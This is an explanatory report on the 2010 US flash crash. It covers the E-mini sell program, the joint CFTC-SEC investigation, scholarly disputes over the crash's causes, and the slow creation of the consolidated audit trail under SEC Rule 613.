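# The 2010 Flash Crash, the Consolidated Audit Trail and the Speed of Regulators

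## What happened on May 6, 2010 and who oversaw the markets

The 2010 flash crash was a sudden fall and recovery of US stock and futures prices on the afternoon of Thursday, May 6, 2010. It lasted about half an hour, and some securities sold for one cent. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points and then regained most of the loss to close down 348, according to *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010), a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye. *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010), a Bloomberg story in InvestmentNews, put the temporary loss at $862 billion in 20 minutes.

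Two federal agencies investigated the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks and the options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and most other derivatives. Their staffs took almost five months to publish a full account, and prosecutors and regulators took nearly five years to charge a trader in connection with that day. The consolidated audit trail (CAT), a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed stocks and options, was meant to make such accounts quick to produce, but it took fourteen years to complete.

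### Order books, market makers and index futures

An exchange matches buyers with sellers through an order book, its list of unexecuted buy and sell orders at each price. Buy orders are called bids, sell orders are called offers, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays in the book until someone agrees to trade at that price. A market order has no price limit, so it trades immediately against whatever orders are in the book, however bad the price.

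Most of the waiting orders in a busy market come from market makers, firms that post bids and offers at the same time and earn the spread between them. A market maker tries not to hold what it buys for long, because if prices fall while it holds a large position, it loses more than it earns from many trades. In a fast decline it therefore lowers its bids, shrinks them or cancels them. By 2010, high-frequency trading firms did much of the market making. They use computers to send and cancel orders in fractions of a second, and they usually hold positions only briefly.

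A small invented example shows how a book empties. The table gives only the bids, in numbers of contracts.

| Bid price | At the start | After a sale of 50 | After market makers cancel | After a sale of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100.00 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,099.75 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,099.50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,098.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,090.00 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first seller sends a market order for 50 contracts. It takes all 40 at 1,100.00 and ten more at 1,099.75, so the price falls by a quarter of a point. On an ordinary day, market makers would replace those bids within moments. Here they have already bought more than they want to hold, so they cancel their remaining bids. A second seller then sells just 15 contracts, ten at 1,098.00 and five at 1,090.00. This order is less than a third the size of the first but moves the price 39 times as far. The next seller finds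 no buyers. The market has lost what traders call liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much.

The contract at the centre of May 6 was the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) describes a futures contract as an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a future date. When an E-mini expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, according to Mondo Visione's *CME's E-Mini S&P 500 Trades Over 75,000 Contracts* (1999), so at an index level of 1,100 one contract represents $55,000 of stock. A fund that owns shares and fears a decline can sell E-minis as a hedge, which is much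 faster than selling hundreds of different shares.

Arbitrage ties the E-mini contract to the stock market. An arbitrageur buys something where it is cheaper and simultaneously sells its equivalent where it is more expensive. The E-mini's nearest equivalent is SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the stocks in the S&P 500 and whose own shares trade on stock exchanges. One E-mini corresponds to 500 SPY shares, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010). Suppose heavy selling pushes the E-mini down to 1,090 while SPY still trades at $110. A contract then costs $54,500, and the matching SPY shares sell for $55,000. Leaving aside interest, dividends and fees, an arbitrageur who buys the contract and sells the shares makes $500, and his selling pushes SPY down too. Others do the same with the individual stocks in the index. This trading keeps prices consistent in calm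 conditions, but in a crash it spreads the selling from one market to the next.

### The half hour

News of the Greek debt crisis had already unsettled investors, volatility was high, and bids were thinning out in many markets by the early afternoon. E-mini trading still looked orderly at first. Terrence Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that the spread was a single tick, a quarter of a point, for most of the hour from 2 to 3 p.m. Eastern time.

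The official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins at 2:32 p.m., when a large investor started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its stock holdings. The agencies did not name the seller, since the Commodity Exchange Act generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such details about traders. Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next minute would be 900.

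Volume is a poor measure of demand because it rises even when traders only pass the same contracts back and forth. A program tied to volume then sells faster, although no new buyer has come in. The same investor had made a sale of similar size within the previous twelve months, using manual orders and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on May 6 took about 20 minutes.

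High-frequency firms and other intermediaries bought the first contracts. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that the high-frequency firms built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, a small fraction of what the program still had to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs were buying E-minis and selling SPY and individual stocks against them, and SPY also fell about 3 percent.

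In the next minute, bids in the E-mini order book shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level and enough to buy only roughly 1,100 contracts. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and had 40,000 to go. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and added only about 200 to their net holdings. In those fifteen seconds the E-mini's price dropped another 1.7 percent, to the day's low of 1,056.

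At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on CME's trading system, called stop logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders with a broker or an exchange, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a stated level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME's system checks whether the latest trade would set off a series of such orders and move the price outside a fixed band, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction. If so, it halts trading before those orders execute. It had done so several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

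Prices began to recover when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the rally by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, but the official findings also show that the E-mini steadied directly after the halt. The sell program kept selling as the market rose, until about 2:51 p.m. By 3 p.m. the E-mini was at about 1,113, having traded within a range of 87.75 points during the hour.

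The worst minutes for individual stocks came after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far too fast. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether to keep trading. Some firms came back with wider spreads and smaller orders, and others withdrew. Many order books were left with only stub quotes, which are bids at a penny or offers at absurdly high prices. Market makers post them only to satisfy a formal duty to quote both sides. Market orders have no price limit, so those that reached these books traded against the stub quotes.

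Prices fell very unevenly. At their lows, some 86 percent of securities were down less than 10 percent from their 2:40 price, the CFTC and SEC staffs reported in May. Among the securities that fell by 60 percent or more, about 70 percent were ETFs. The staffs had several possible explanations but had not yet tested them. Stop-loss orders could have triggered one another in individual stocks, which had no equivalent of CME's stop logic across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its own trading in some shares, and orders may have gone to other venues with fewer bids. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the home exchange of almost all ETFs, under a rule that allows this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to answer.

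Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m., but some trades had been made at absurd prices. After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. This canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Sellers in those trades got their shares back, but an investor who had sold at 55 percent below the 2:40 price did not. No published rule had set the 60 percent threshold in advance.

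CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, the day after the final report's date, that "there was no one culprit". CME objected to the weight that the agencies had put on the fund's sale. By the figures in CME's reply, reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the sale made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume.

### Two agencies and the self-regulatory organizations

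The crash spread through markets overseen by two different agencies. The CFTC oversaw the fund's sale of E-minis. When an arbitrageur bought those contracts and sold SPY as a single trade to make one profit, the CFTC oversaw the purchase and the SEC oversaw the sale. The SEC alone oversaw the penny trades in stocks and ETFs.

The division between the SEC and the CFTC owes more to history than to design. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. At the time, most futures were contracts on farm products. Congress created the CFTC in 1974, when futures trading was about to spread to interest rates and stock indexes, and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over futures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Who Regulates Whom*. The CFTC therefore regulates futures on broad stock indexes, even though their value is based on stock prices. The House and Senate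 Agriculture Committees still oversee the CFTC.

The two commissions had begun to harmonize their rules before the crash. Their joint report of October 2009 made 20 recommendations, including the creation of a joint advisory committee on emerging regulatory issues. The crash became the first item on the committee's agenda, and the staffs of both agencies addressed their findings to it.

Neither the SEC nor the CFTC runs a market. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) do the daily policing of the securities markets. They include the stock and options exchanges and FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers and examines them. The exchanges were well established before 1934, when Congress placed the SEC above them but left them in charge of their own members. An SRO must have rules for disciplining its members. To add a rule, it submits a proposal to the SEC, which publishes it for comment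 and then decides whether to approve it. Futures exchanges such as CME have similar duties under the CFTC. The exchanges held the order books for May 6, and they and FINRA, rather than the SEC, cancelled the trades.

### The trading halts that came within weeks

Regulators introduced new trading halts quickly. On June 10, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a rule, proposed by the exchanges and FINRA, that stops trading in a stock for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moves 10 percent or more within five minutes. None of the existing market-wide circuit breakers had gone off on May 6. The new halts began as a pilot for S&P 500 stocks, and the exchanges could start applying them the next day. On September 10 the SEC (2010) extended the pilot to the Russell 1000 and some ETFs, and approved published thresholds for cancelling trades. If a disruption affected more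 than 20 stocks and no halt applied, the threshold would be 30 percent from the reference price. The SEC's staff had not finished explaining the crash on either date, but the halts needed only a stock's recent prices and a clock, which every exchange had. To explain the crash, the staff needed order records from many firms and venues, which nobody had standardized.

### Four delays

How fast regulators responded to the May 6 crash depends on which of their several jobs is considered. Four delays are worth measuring separately, each counted from the crash.

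Detection ends when a body with the power to act knows that something has gone wrong. On May 6 this took hours at most. The fall was visible on every trading screen, and the SEC (2010) and the CFTC said in a joint statement that day that they were reviewing the afternoon's "unusual trading activity". But they had noticed a movement in prices, and a particular trader's misconduct can go undetected even when everyone has seen the price movement it was part of.

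How long it took to reconstruct the crash, establishing what happened, in what order and through whose actions, depends on how complete an account one asks for. When Schapiro and Gensler (2010) released the final report, they pointed out in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that a preliminary report had come out after 12 days. The preliminary report included the large seller and the five-second pause, but it offered most of its explanations as working hypotheses, and investigators could not yet completely rule out a typing error or computer hacking. The final report is dated September 30, 147 days after the crash. The advisory committee's recommendations followed on February 18, 2011, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

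Investigators can reconstruct a single afternoon of trading by gathering the data by hand, with a method they use only once. A lasting record requires a permanent system that collects and links every day's orders, so that the data already exists when the next inquiry begins. For stocks and options, that system is the consolidated audit trail, which took fourteen years to put in place.

Charging ends when an authority formally accuses a named person or firm. It requires attribution, which means tying an action in the record to whoever is answerable for it, and often proof of what that person intended. For May 6 this delay was nearly five years. In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution so that others misread supply or demand.

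## How investigators reconstructed the crash

The SEC and the CFTC investigated the crash together, but they started from different records. E-minis traded on one exchange, so the CFTC could get most of what it needed from CME. A single stock could trade on many exchanges and through brokers' own systems, and nobody held a complete record of the orders. The SEC had to request partial records and combine them.

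In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* on May 11, five days after the crash, Chilton (2010) urged the SEC and the CFTC to bring in outside experts if they needed them, and called "we don't know" an unacceptable answer. The agencies got outside advice from their first joint advisory committee. Its eight members included former heads of both agencies, the Nobel laureates Robert Engle and Joseph Stiglitz, and Maureen O'Hara, a finance professor at Cornell, according to the SEC (2010) transcript of the committee's first meeting on May 24. O'Hara and two co-authors later published their own explanation of the crash.

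### The first twelve days

The CFTC found the large seller within five days of the crash. About 250 firms had executed E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., according to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC staffs. CFTC staff looked most closely at the ten accounts with the largest long positions, which gain when the price rises, and the ten with the largest short positions, which gain when it falls. Nearly all of them had both bought and sold during the hour, but the large fund's account had only sold. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, described its trading to a House subcommittee on May 11.

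Identifying the seller did not establish how the sale had affected prices. In the preliminary report, the staffs wrote only that considerable selling pressure at a vulnerable moment may have contributed to the decline. More than four months later, the same staffs began their account of the crash with the sale.

The SEC's staff knew less about the stock market at this stage. They could see from trade prices which securities had fallen and when, and they could examine the trades that the exchanges had canceled. Short sales, in which the seller delivers borrowed shares, made up about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90 percent over the next five minutes. The staff could not tell from these percentages who had wanted to sell, because a short sale may come from a speculator or from a broker that takes over a customer's order and sells in its own name.

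Investigators needed records of orders as well as trades to answer other questions. Some people argued that the NYSE's slower trading in some shares had made the fall worse, while others said it had given buyers time to arrive and absorb some of the selling. Choosing between these views requires knowing where the orders went after the NYSE slowed down and what bids were waiting there.

The staff used the times at which exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca to partly test whether those decisions contributed to the crash. According to slides that the SEC (2010) staff showed the committee on May 24, Nasdaq decided to stop at 2:37, its smaller sister exchange at 2:39, BATS at 2:49 and the National Stock Exchange at 2:51. The last two decisions came after the E-mini had reached its low, so they cannot have caused the fall in futures, although they may have hurt ETFs. The staff cautioned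 in the slides that the findings rested on initial data and could change.

The preliminary report listed six working hypotheses. The staffs explained that even a few hours of trading involved thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points, and that the methods for collecting the data were "neither standardized nor fully automated".

### What the stock-market records left out

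Twenty days after the crash, the SEC (2010) proposed the consolidated audit trail, and its proposal described the records that regulators then used. The best known were the blue sheets, records of executed trades that brokers supply on request. Until the late 1980s these were paper forms that regulators mailed to brokers, who filled them in by hand. By 2010 brokers sent the same kind of information electronically.

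| Record | Source | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sheets | Brokers, on request | Executed trades, with price, quantity, account and customer details | Orders, cancellations and the time of each trade; often the beneficial owner |
| Equity cleared reports | National Securities Clearing Corporation | Each clearing firm's number of trades and volume in each stock, at the end of the day | Orders, customers and times |
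| Order Audit Trail System (OATS) | FINRA | The stages of each order in Nasdaq-listed and over-the-counter shares | NYSE-listed shares, customers' identities, and events after an order went to an exchange |
| Order Tracking System (OTS) | NYSE | The stages of each order in shares listed on the NYSE and NYSE Amex | Other shares, customers' identities, and events after an order went to another market |
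| Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS) | Options exchanges | Orders, quotations and trades in listed options | Shares and customers' identities |
| Other stock exchanges' records | Each exchange and its members | Detailed order records on some exchanges, ordinary business records on others | A common format; on some exchanges, routing details and order numbers |

The blue sheets worked well for investigating suspicious trading in one company's shares. An investigator could start with the equity cleared report, which showed the clearing firms (the firms that settle trades) with the most activity in the stock, and then send blue-sheet requests to brokers to get the names of customers. The SEC considered the blue sheets less useful for reconstructing heavy trading across many stocks. They did not give the time of a trade, and on May 6 a trade at a normal price and a trade at one cent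 could be only a few seconds apart.

The SEC tried to improve the blue sheets after the crash. In July 2011 it adopted a rule requiring brokers to add execution times to the records of large traders. In April 2012 it had to give brokers more time to change their systems, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012).

OATS, OTS and COATS grew out of enforcement cases. The SEC brought proceedings against FINRA's predecessor in 1996, the NYSE in 1999 and four options exchanges in 2000, alleging that they had failed to police their members or enforce their rules. The settlements required each of them to build or help build an audit trail. Each system therefore covered the market of the organizations in that case, and nobody had designed the systems to work together.

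A single order could be hard to trace. Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 1,000 shares of an NYSE-listed company. The broker sends the order to the NYSE, which sells 400 shares and routes the other 600 to a second exchange. That exchange sells 100 shares, and the broker then cancels the last 500. The NYSE's records contain the original order and show that 600 shares went elsewhere. The second exchange's records list the 600-share order under a new number, perhaps without the name of the fund's broker. Only the blue sheets name the fund, and they list the 500 shares sold but not the times of the sales or the 500 shares canceled.

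An investigator then has to match the records by stock, size, price and approximate time, and in a busy market many orders may fit equally well. If the fund had used two brokers, the exchanges' records would not have shown that both orders came from the same customer. Regulators could ask each broker for the customer's name, but the SEC acknowledged that this could cause significant delays.

The exchanges pooled some of their records through the Intermarket Surveillance Group. In 2003, Nasdaq told the SEC that this combined record arrived two days late and identified only clearing firms. The group replied that no other market had reported problems with the timing.

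### From order books to the final report

CME's records held every E-mini order in one place, so CFTC staff did not have to match orders across exchanges. CME Group noted in its account of the day that the stock market has no central order book, so nobody could directly compare order book depth in stocks and futures.

To get a similar view of one stock, an analyst has to obtain the order book from each exchange, convert the files to a common format, and line up the clocks. The analyst then has to add together the shares at each price, and repeat this for every moment and stock under study. The final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs has a chapter on order books that examines how liquidity changed as prices fell and gives detailed data for selected securities.

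The futures records also let CFTC staff connect each trade to an account, so they could separate investors who wanted to change their holdings from firms that bought contracts to resell them soon afterwards. The final report calls the investors fundamental buyers and sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 E-minis net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The large fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales. The SEC could not have made the same calculation from the stock audit trails alone, because they left out customers' identities.

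Even a complete record of orders does not show why traders placed or canceled them. It can show that a market maker canceled its bids at 2:45, but the cause might have been a loss limit in the firm's software or an employee who distrusted the prices. The staffs therefore also interviewed market participants (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010).

Firms told the staffs that the price moves had looked extreme enough to be data errors. Some were close to their limits on risk or losses, and some doubted that their systems could handle the volume. They also feared that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. A firm might buy shares at a very low price on one exchange and sell them at a higher price on another. If the first exchange then cancelled the purchase but the sale stood, the firm would have sold shares it did not own, just as prices were recovering. A firm with this worry may stop trading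 even when prices look attractive. The staffs could check when a firm had withdrawn much more easily than they could check its reasons. Interviews are weaker evidence than order records, since a firm that left the market has an interest in giving a respectable reason.

The final report's main lesson was that a program selling a large quantity without regard to price can cause extreme movements in a market already under stress. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quoted Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, who took the report to mean that high-frequency traders were not responsible and that "there was no market manipulation". The 2015 charges against Sarao put the claim about manipulation in doubt.

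### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the official account as soon as it appeared. The exchange said that the fund's program made less than 5 percent of the sales in the three and a half minutes before prices hit their low, and that more than half of the program's selling came later, while prices were rising.

CME's percentages are consistent with the final report because they are shares of total volume, which includes the contracts that high-frequency firms traded back and forth. CME Group counted about 1.08 million E-minis traded between 2:30 and 3 p.m., so the fund's 75,000 contracts were about 7 percent of volume in that half hour. But the 35,000 contracts it sold before the low were more than 40 percent of the net sales by fundamental sellers.

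The second comparison is more useful for judging the effect on prices, because somebody had to hold the contracts that investors sold. Without the program, fundamental sellers would have sold roughly 45,000 contracts net before the low, slightly fewer than fundamental buyers bought. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, which is unlikely, since the falling price must have led some investors to sell and others to buy.

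Nanex, a company that sold market data, obtained a list of the fund's trades and raised two further objections. It said that the program mostly placed offers and waited for buyers, and that it stopped when prices fell sharply. This weakens the claim that the program pushed the price down by selling straight into the bids. However, an offer waiting in the order book still adds to supply, and high-frequency firms that accepted such offers soon had contracts of their own to sell.

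The second objection concerned the stock market. Nanex found that NYSE quotes began to lag behind those from other exchanges at 2:42:46, and the lag eventually affected more than 250 stocks. As prices fell, the NYSE's old bids appeared higher than other exchanges' offers, so trading systems may have sent sell orders to the NYSE for bids that no longer existed. The E-mini was already falling by then, so the delays cannot have started the decline, but they could still have misled traders in individual stocks, where the worst prices came later. The CFTC and SEC staffs examined problems with market data in a separate section of the final report but did not identify them as the main cause.

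In a June 2010 survey by Market Strategies International, over 80 percent of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the primary contributors to the day's volatility. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, used the CFTC's account-level records of E-mini trades from May 3 to May 6. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and classed only 16 as high-frequency traders.

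These 16 accounts traded on May 6 much as they had on the three previous days, with high volumes and small holdings. The study concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash. Still, their normal behavior helps explain its depth. Firms that usually hold only a few thousand contracts between them cannot absorb the difference when investors want to sell 30,000 more contracts than other investors want to buy.

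Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of trouble before the large sale began. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), they argued that order flow had become "toxic" for market makers, meaning that market makers were losing money to traders who knew more than they did about where prices were going. Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into buckets of equal volume and compares buying with selling in each:

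VPIN = (sum of the differences between buy and sell volume in each bucket) ÷ (total volume)

The difference between buys and sells in each bucket counts as positive, whichever is larger. For example, if three buckets of 1,000 contracts have 500 buys and 500 sells, 700 buys and 300 sells, and 100 buys and 900 sells, the differences are 0, 400 and 800. VPIN is 1,200 divided by 3,000, or 0.4. In the study, each bucket held one-fiftieth of an average day's volume, and VPIN covered the latest 50. The study reported that VPIN had been unusually high for hours and reached a record for the E-mini at 2:30, two minutes before the fund's program started. If so, market makers were already under strain, and regulators could have had a warning.

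Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). VPIN depends on deciding whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Easley and his co-authors had estimated this from price changes over short intervals. Andersen and Bondarenko used CME files that recorded the best bid and offer around each trade, which let them identify the side that started it almost perfectly. With this classification, VPIN moved in the opposite direction. They also found that even the original version peaked after the crash and gave no useful forecast beyond what volume and volatility already provided.

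Easley and his co-authors replied that the trader who starts a trade is not always the one with better information, because well-informed traders also place limit orders and wait. That is a fair point about the classification, but VPIN would still not work as an early warning if it only rises along with volatility.

*A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) examined the link between the E-mini and SPY. In the official account, arbitrage spread the selling from futures to stocks. Menkveld and Yueshen compared prices in the two markets at very short intervals and found that this arbitrage broke down shortly before the worst of the fall. Until then, arbitrageurs who sold SPY also bought E-minis, so demand in the stock market supported the futures price. Once they stopped, E-mini sellers had to rely on the few bids left on CME. Both accounts can be right,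 since arbitrage could have spread the selling at first and then failed.

Most of the earlier studies used trades or the best available prices. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) analyzed the entire E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, including orders that never traded. They found the data consistent with the official explanation, in which a large and badly executed sale hit a market already under stress. In their simulation, these two conditions could produce a crash without spoofing. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the real crash.

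### Gathering the data and explaining it

The agencies dated their reports but did not say when each set of records arrived, so any split of the 147 days between gathering and interpreting data is an estimate. For futures, interpretation seems to have taken most of the time. By May 11, the CFTC knew when the large seller had traded and its share of volume. It took another 142 days to publish the full explanation of how the sale had affected other traders and the stock market.

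Gathering and matching data probably took a larger share of the time for stocks. In *A Step in the Right Direction*, a trade-press column, Thomases described dozens of regulators working for four months through separate audit trails, with data that was mismatched and at times inaccurate or inaccessible. He gave no source for those figures, and the four months would have included a good deal of analysis. The SEC wrote in 2012 that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data", but it was then justifying an expensive new system and had reason to stress the faults of the old ones.

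The two kinds of work also overlapped. Staff had to check data before they could rely on it, and they might have to ask an exchange for more to test a new hypothesis. The SEC was also designing trading halts with the exchanges while it investigated, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, told senators in her SEC testimony on May 20. Friction between the agencies might also have slowed the investigation, but the public evidence does not show it. In his CFTC (2010) testimony the same day, Gensler praised the two staffs for working cooperatively, but he was unlikely to criticize the SEC while its chairman was testifying beside him.

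The academic dispute is better evidence of how long interpretation can take. CME had a complete record of E-mini orders from the start, yet researchers were still publishing new explanations nine years later. A similar record for stocks would have spared the SEC much of the work of requesting and matching data, but it would not have shown how prices would have moved without the fund's sale, which is what most of the dispute is about.

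## Why the consolidated audit trail took fourteen years to complete

The SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail on May 26, 2010. On July 15, 2024, the self-regulatory organizations (SROs), meaning the exchanges and FINRA, told the SEC that the system was complete. Almost half of that time had passed before anyone had permission to start building it.

| Step | Deadline | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
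| SEC proposes the audit trail | – | May 26, 2010 |
| SEC adopts Rule 613 | – | July 2012 |
| SROs submit a plan | April 28, 2013, later moved to September 30, 2014 | September 30, 2014 |
| SEC approves the plan | – | November 15, 2016 |
| SROs choose Thesys to build the system | January 2017 | January 2017 |
| Exchanges and FINRA start sending data | November 15, 2017 | November 2018, with parts of the system missing |
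| SROs replace Thesys with FINRA | – | February 2019 |
| Brokers start sending stock orders | November 15, 2018 for large firms | June 2020 |
| FINRA retires its older audit trail, OATS | – | September 1, 2021 |
| SROs declare the system complete | End of 2022 | July 15, 2024 |

### How far the proposal had got before the crash

The SEC had a proposal ready within 20 days because its staff had started work more than a year before the crash. In her February speech *Looking Ahead and Moving Forward*, Schapiro (2010) recalled that staff had sent her the idea shortly after she became chairman in early 2009. She set up a task force early that summer and expected the Commission to consider its recommendations in spring 2010. She repeated the forecast in her *Keynote Address at the Compliance and Legal Society* (2010) on the morning of May 6, hours before prices collapsed.

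In 2003 Nasdaq had already asked the SEC to make every market that traded Nasdaq-listed shares adopt an audit trail identical to OATS. Some commenters wanted a uniform trail, but several warned about the cost to brokers, and one worried about how uniformity would affect each market's structure. The SEC asked for views on the subject again in 2004, but no rule followed for six years.

The crash therefore did not prompt the proposal, although it may have sped it up. American Banker's *SEC Seeks Audit Trail on Market Data* reported that the crash had put pressure on the SEC to move faster, but the proposal date of May 26 was still within the spring timeframe that Schapiro had already announced. The crash mainly strengthened her argument. In *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, Schapiro (2010) told the other commissioners that regulators' technology for collecting data was often as much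 as two decades behind that of the firms they regulated.

### Why the SEC gave up live reporting

Under the proposal, exchanges and brokers would have sent most of their order records to a central database in real time, which the SEC defined as immediately, with no built-in delay. Regulators could then have followed orders across all the stock and options markets as they happened, and Schapiro promised that they would be able to reconstruct trading quickly.

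The SEC (2012) counted 64 comment letters on the proposed audit trail when it adopted the final rule, and only two opposed the proposal. Most of the argument was about live reporting, the amount of detail in each record, and the cost.

FINRA strongly supported the audit trail but thought the SEC had "significantly overvalued" live data. In *Comment Letter on Securities Exchange Act Release No. 62174*, FINRA's corporate secretary, Asquith (2010), explained that OATS ran more than 152 checks on each order event and rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, which brokers then had to correct. She argued that anyone who used the data before these checks might get a severely distorted picture of trading.

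OATS received over 300 million order events a day and rejected only about one in 700. Errors at that rate would hardly affect an analysis of the whole market, although they could matter a great deal to someone tracing a single order. FINRA's figures for May 6 are better evidence for its case. About 50 million order events from that day, or 6 percent of the OATS data, arrived after the next morning's deadline. Live data would have been least reliable that day, when regulators most wanted it. FINRA also feared that live reporting would slow down firms' trading systems at such times.

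SIFMA, the brokers' main trade association, wrote that the project was difficult to justify without a clear understanding of how regulators would use real-time data. Wells Fargo Advisors argued that accurate information is often not available until some time after a trade, according to WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*.

Others thought live reporting was possible and useful. One commenter told the SEC that its existing systems could support live reporting, which might be easier than sending data in batches. Giles Nelson of Progress Software, a company that sold tools for monitoring trading, told WatersTechnology that regulators needed to spot patterns as they formed, such as a trader trying to manipulate the market or a faulty program sending too many orders. The article added that regulators needed raw, uncorrected data to see what had set off an event. Raw data can help explain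 an event because a trading program reacts to the data it receives at the time, including any errors, but investigators can store that data and study it later without a live feed.

SIFMA also suggested a compromise. Firms' trading systems already produced "drop copies", duplicates of the messages they sent when they placed, changed or filled an order. Brokers could forward a limited set of these with a delay of 10 to 15 minutes and send the full records later. FINRA still doubted the value of this, but in *FINRA Blueprint for a Consolidated Audit Trail* (Ketchum, 2011), its chief executive offered to accept the drop copies and make them available to regulators within about an hour of receiving them.

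The SEC dropped the requirement for live reporting. Under the final rule, exchanges and brokers had to report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. They could send data earlier, but the SROs' plan could not require it, which also ruled out mandatory drop copies. The SEC acknowledged that live data might help with some enforcement investigations and with surveillance across markets, but it thought most of the audit trail's benefits did not depend on live data. It wanted the SROs to concentrate on identifying customers, linking the stages of each order, and adding options and market makers' quotes. The later deadline also matched the one for OATS, which made it easier to build on existing systems.

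The overnight delay mattered little for reconstructing a crash. The SEC and CFTC staffs took 147 days to explain May 6, and a complete record on the morning of May 7 would have helped them almost as much as one on the afternoon of May 6. A live feed would also have given officials little chance to intervene, since the E-mini's steepest fall took only a few minutes. It could have been more useful against a manipulator who repeats the same trick for weeks, though even then an overnight delay is short compared with the time needed to build a case.

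In 2012 the SEC dropped live reporting, one of the hardest technical requirements, but the SROs still took another twelve years to complete the system.

### A rule that ordered a plan

Before anyone could build the audit trail, Rule 613 required the SROs to write a national market system plan, a joint agreement that takes effect once the SEC approves it. The SROs would choose a builder only after that approval, and the deadlines for sending data would not begin to run until then. An SEC official was pleased with the vote but told Markets Media, paraphrasing Churchill, that it was "just the end of the beginning".

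The SEC (2010) first proposed giving the SROs 90 days to write the plan. Exchanges would have had one year from the plan's approval to start sending data, and brokers two years. Wells Fargo Advisors calculated that the full schedule came to 32 months, called it "woefully short" and suggested five years. FINRA also considered the dates unrealistic. The proposal gave the SROs two months to update their surveillance programs once data began to arrive, but Asquith expected the update to take at least a year.

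In the final rule the SEC gave the SROs 270 days for the plan and small brokers an extra year to begin reporting. It also made the plan much harder to write. The 2010 proposal had settled many design questions itself, such as a single electronic format for all reports. Commenters had asked for more freedom, and some had recommended that the SEC set out what regulators needed and perhaps invite bids. The final rule therefore left many of these choices to the SROs, but required them to explain each one. Their plan had to:

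- describe the alternatives they had considered and why they had rejected them;
- estimate the costs, and the effects on competition;
- give the error rates they expected and a process for correcting errors;
- report how they had consulted brokers and what they had done with the answers;
- set a timetable for retiring older systems that the audit trail would duplicate.

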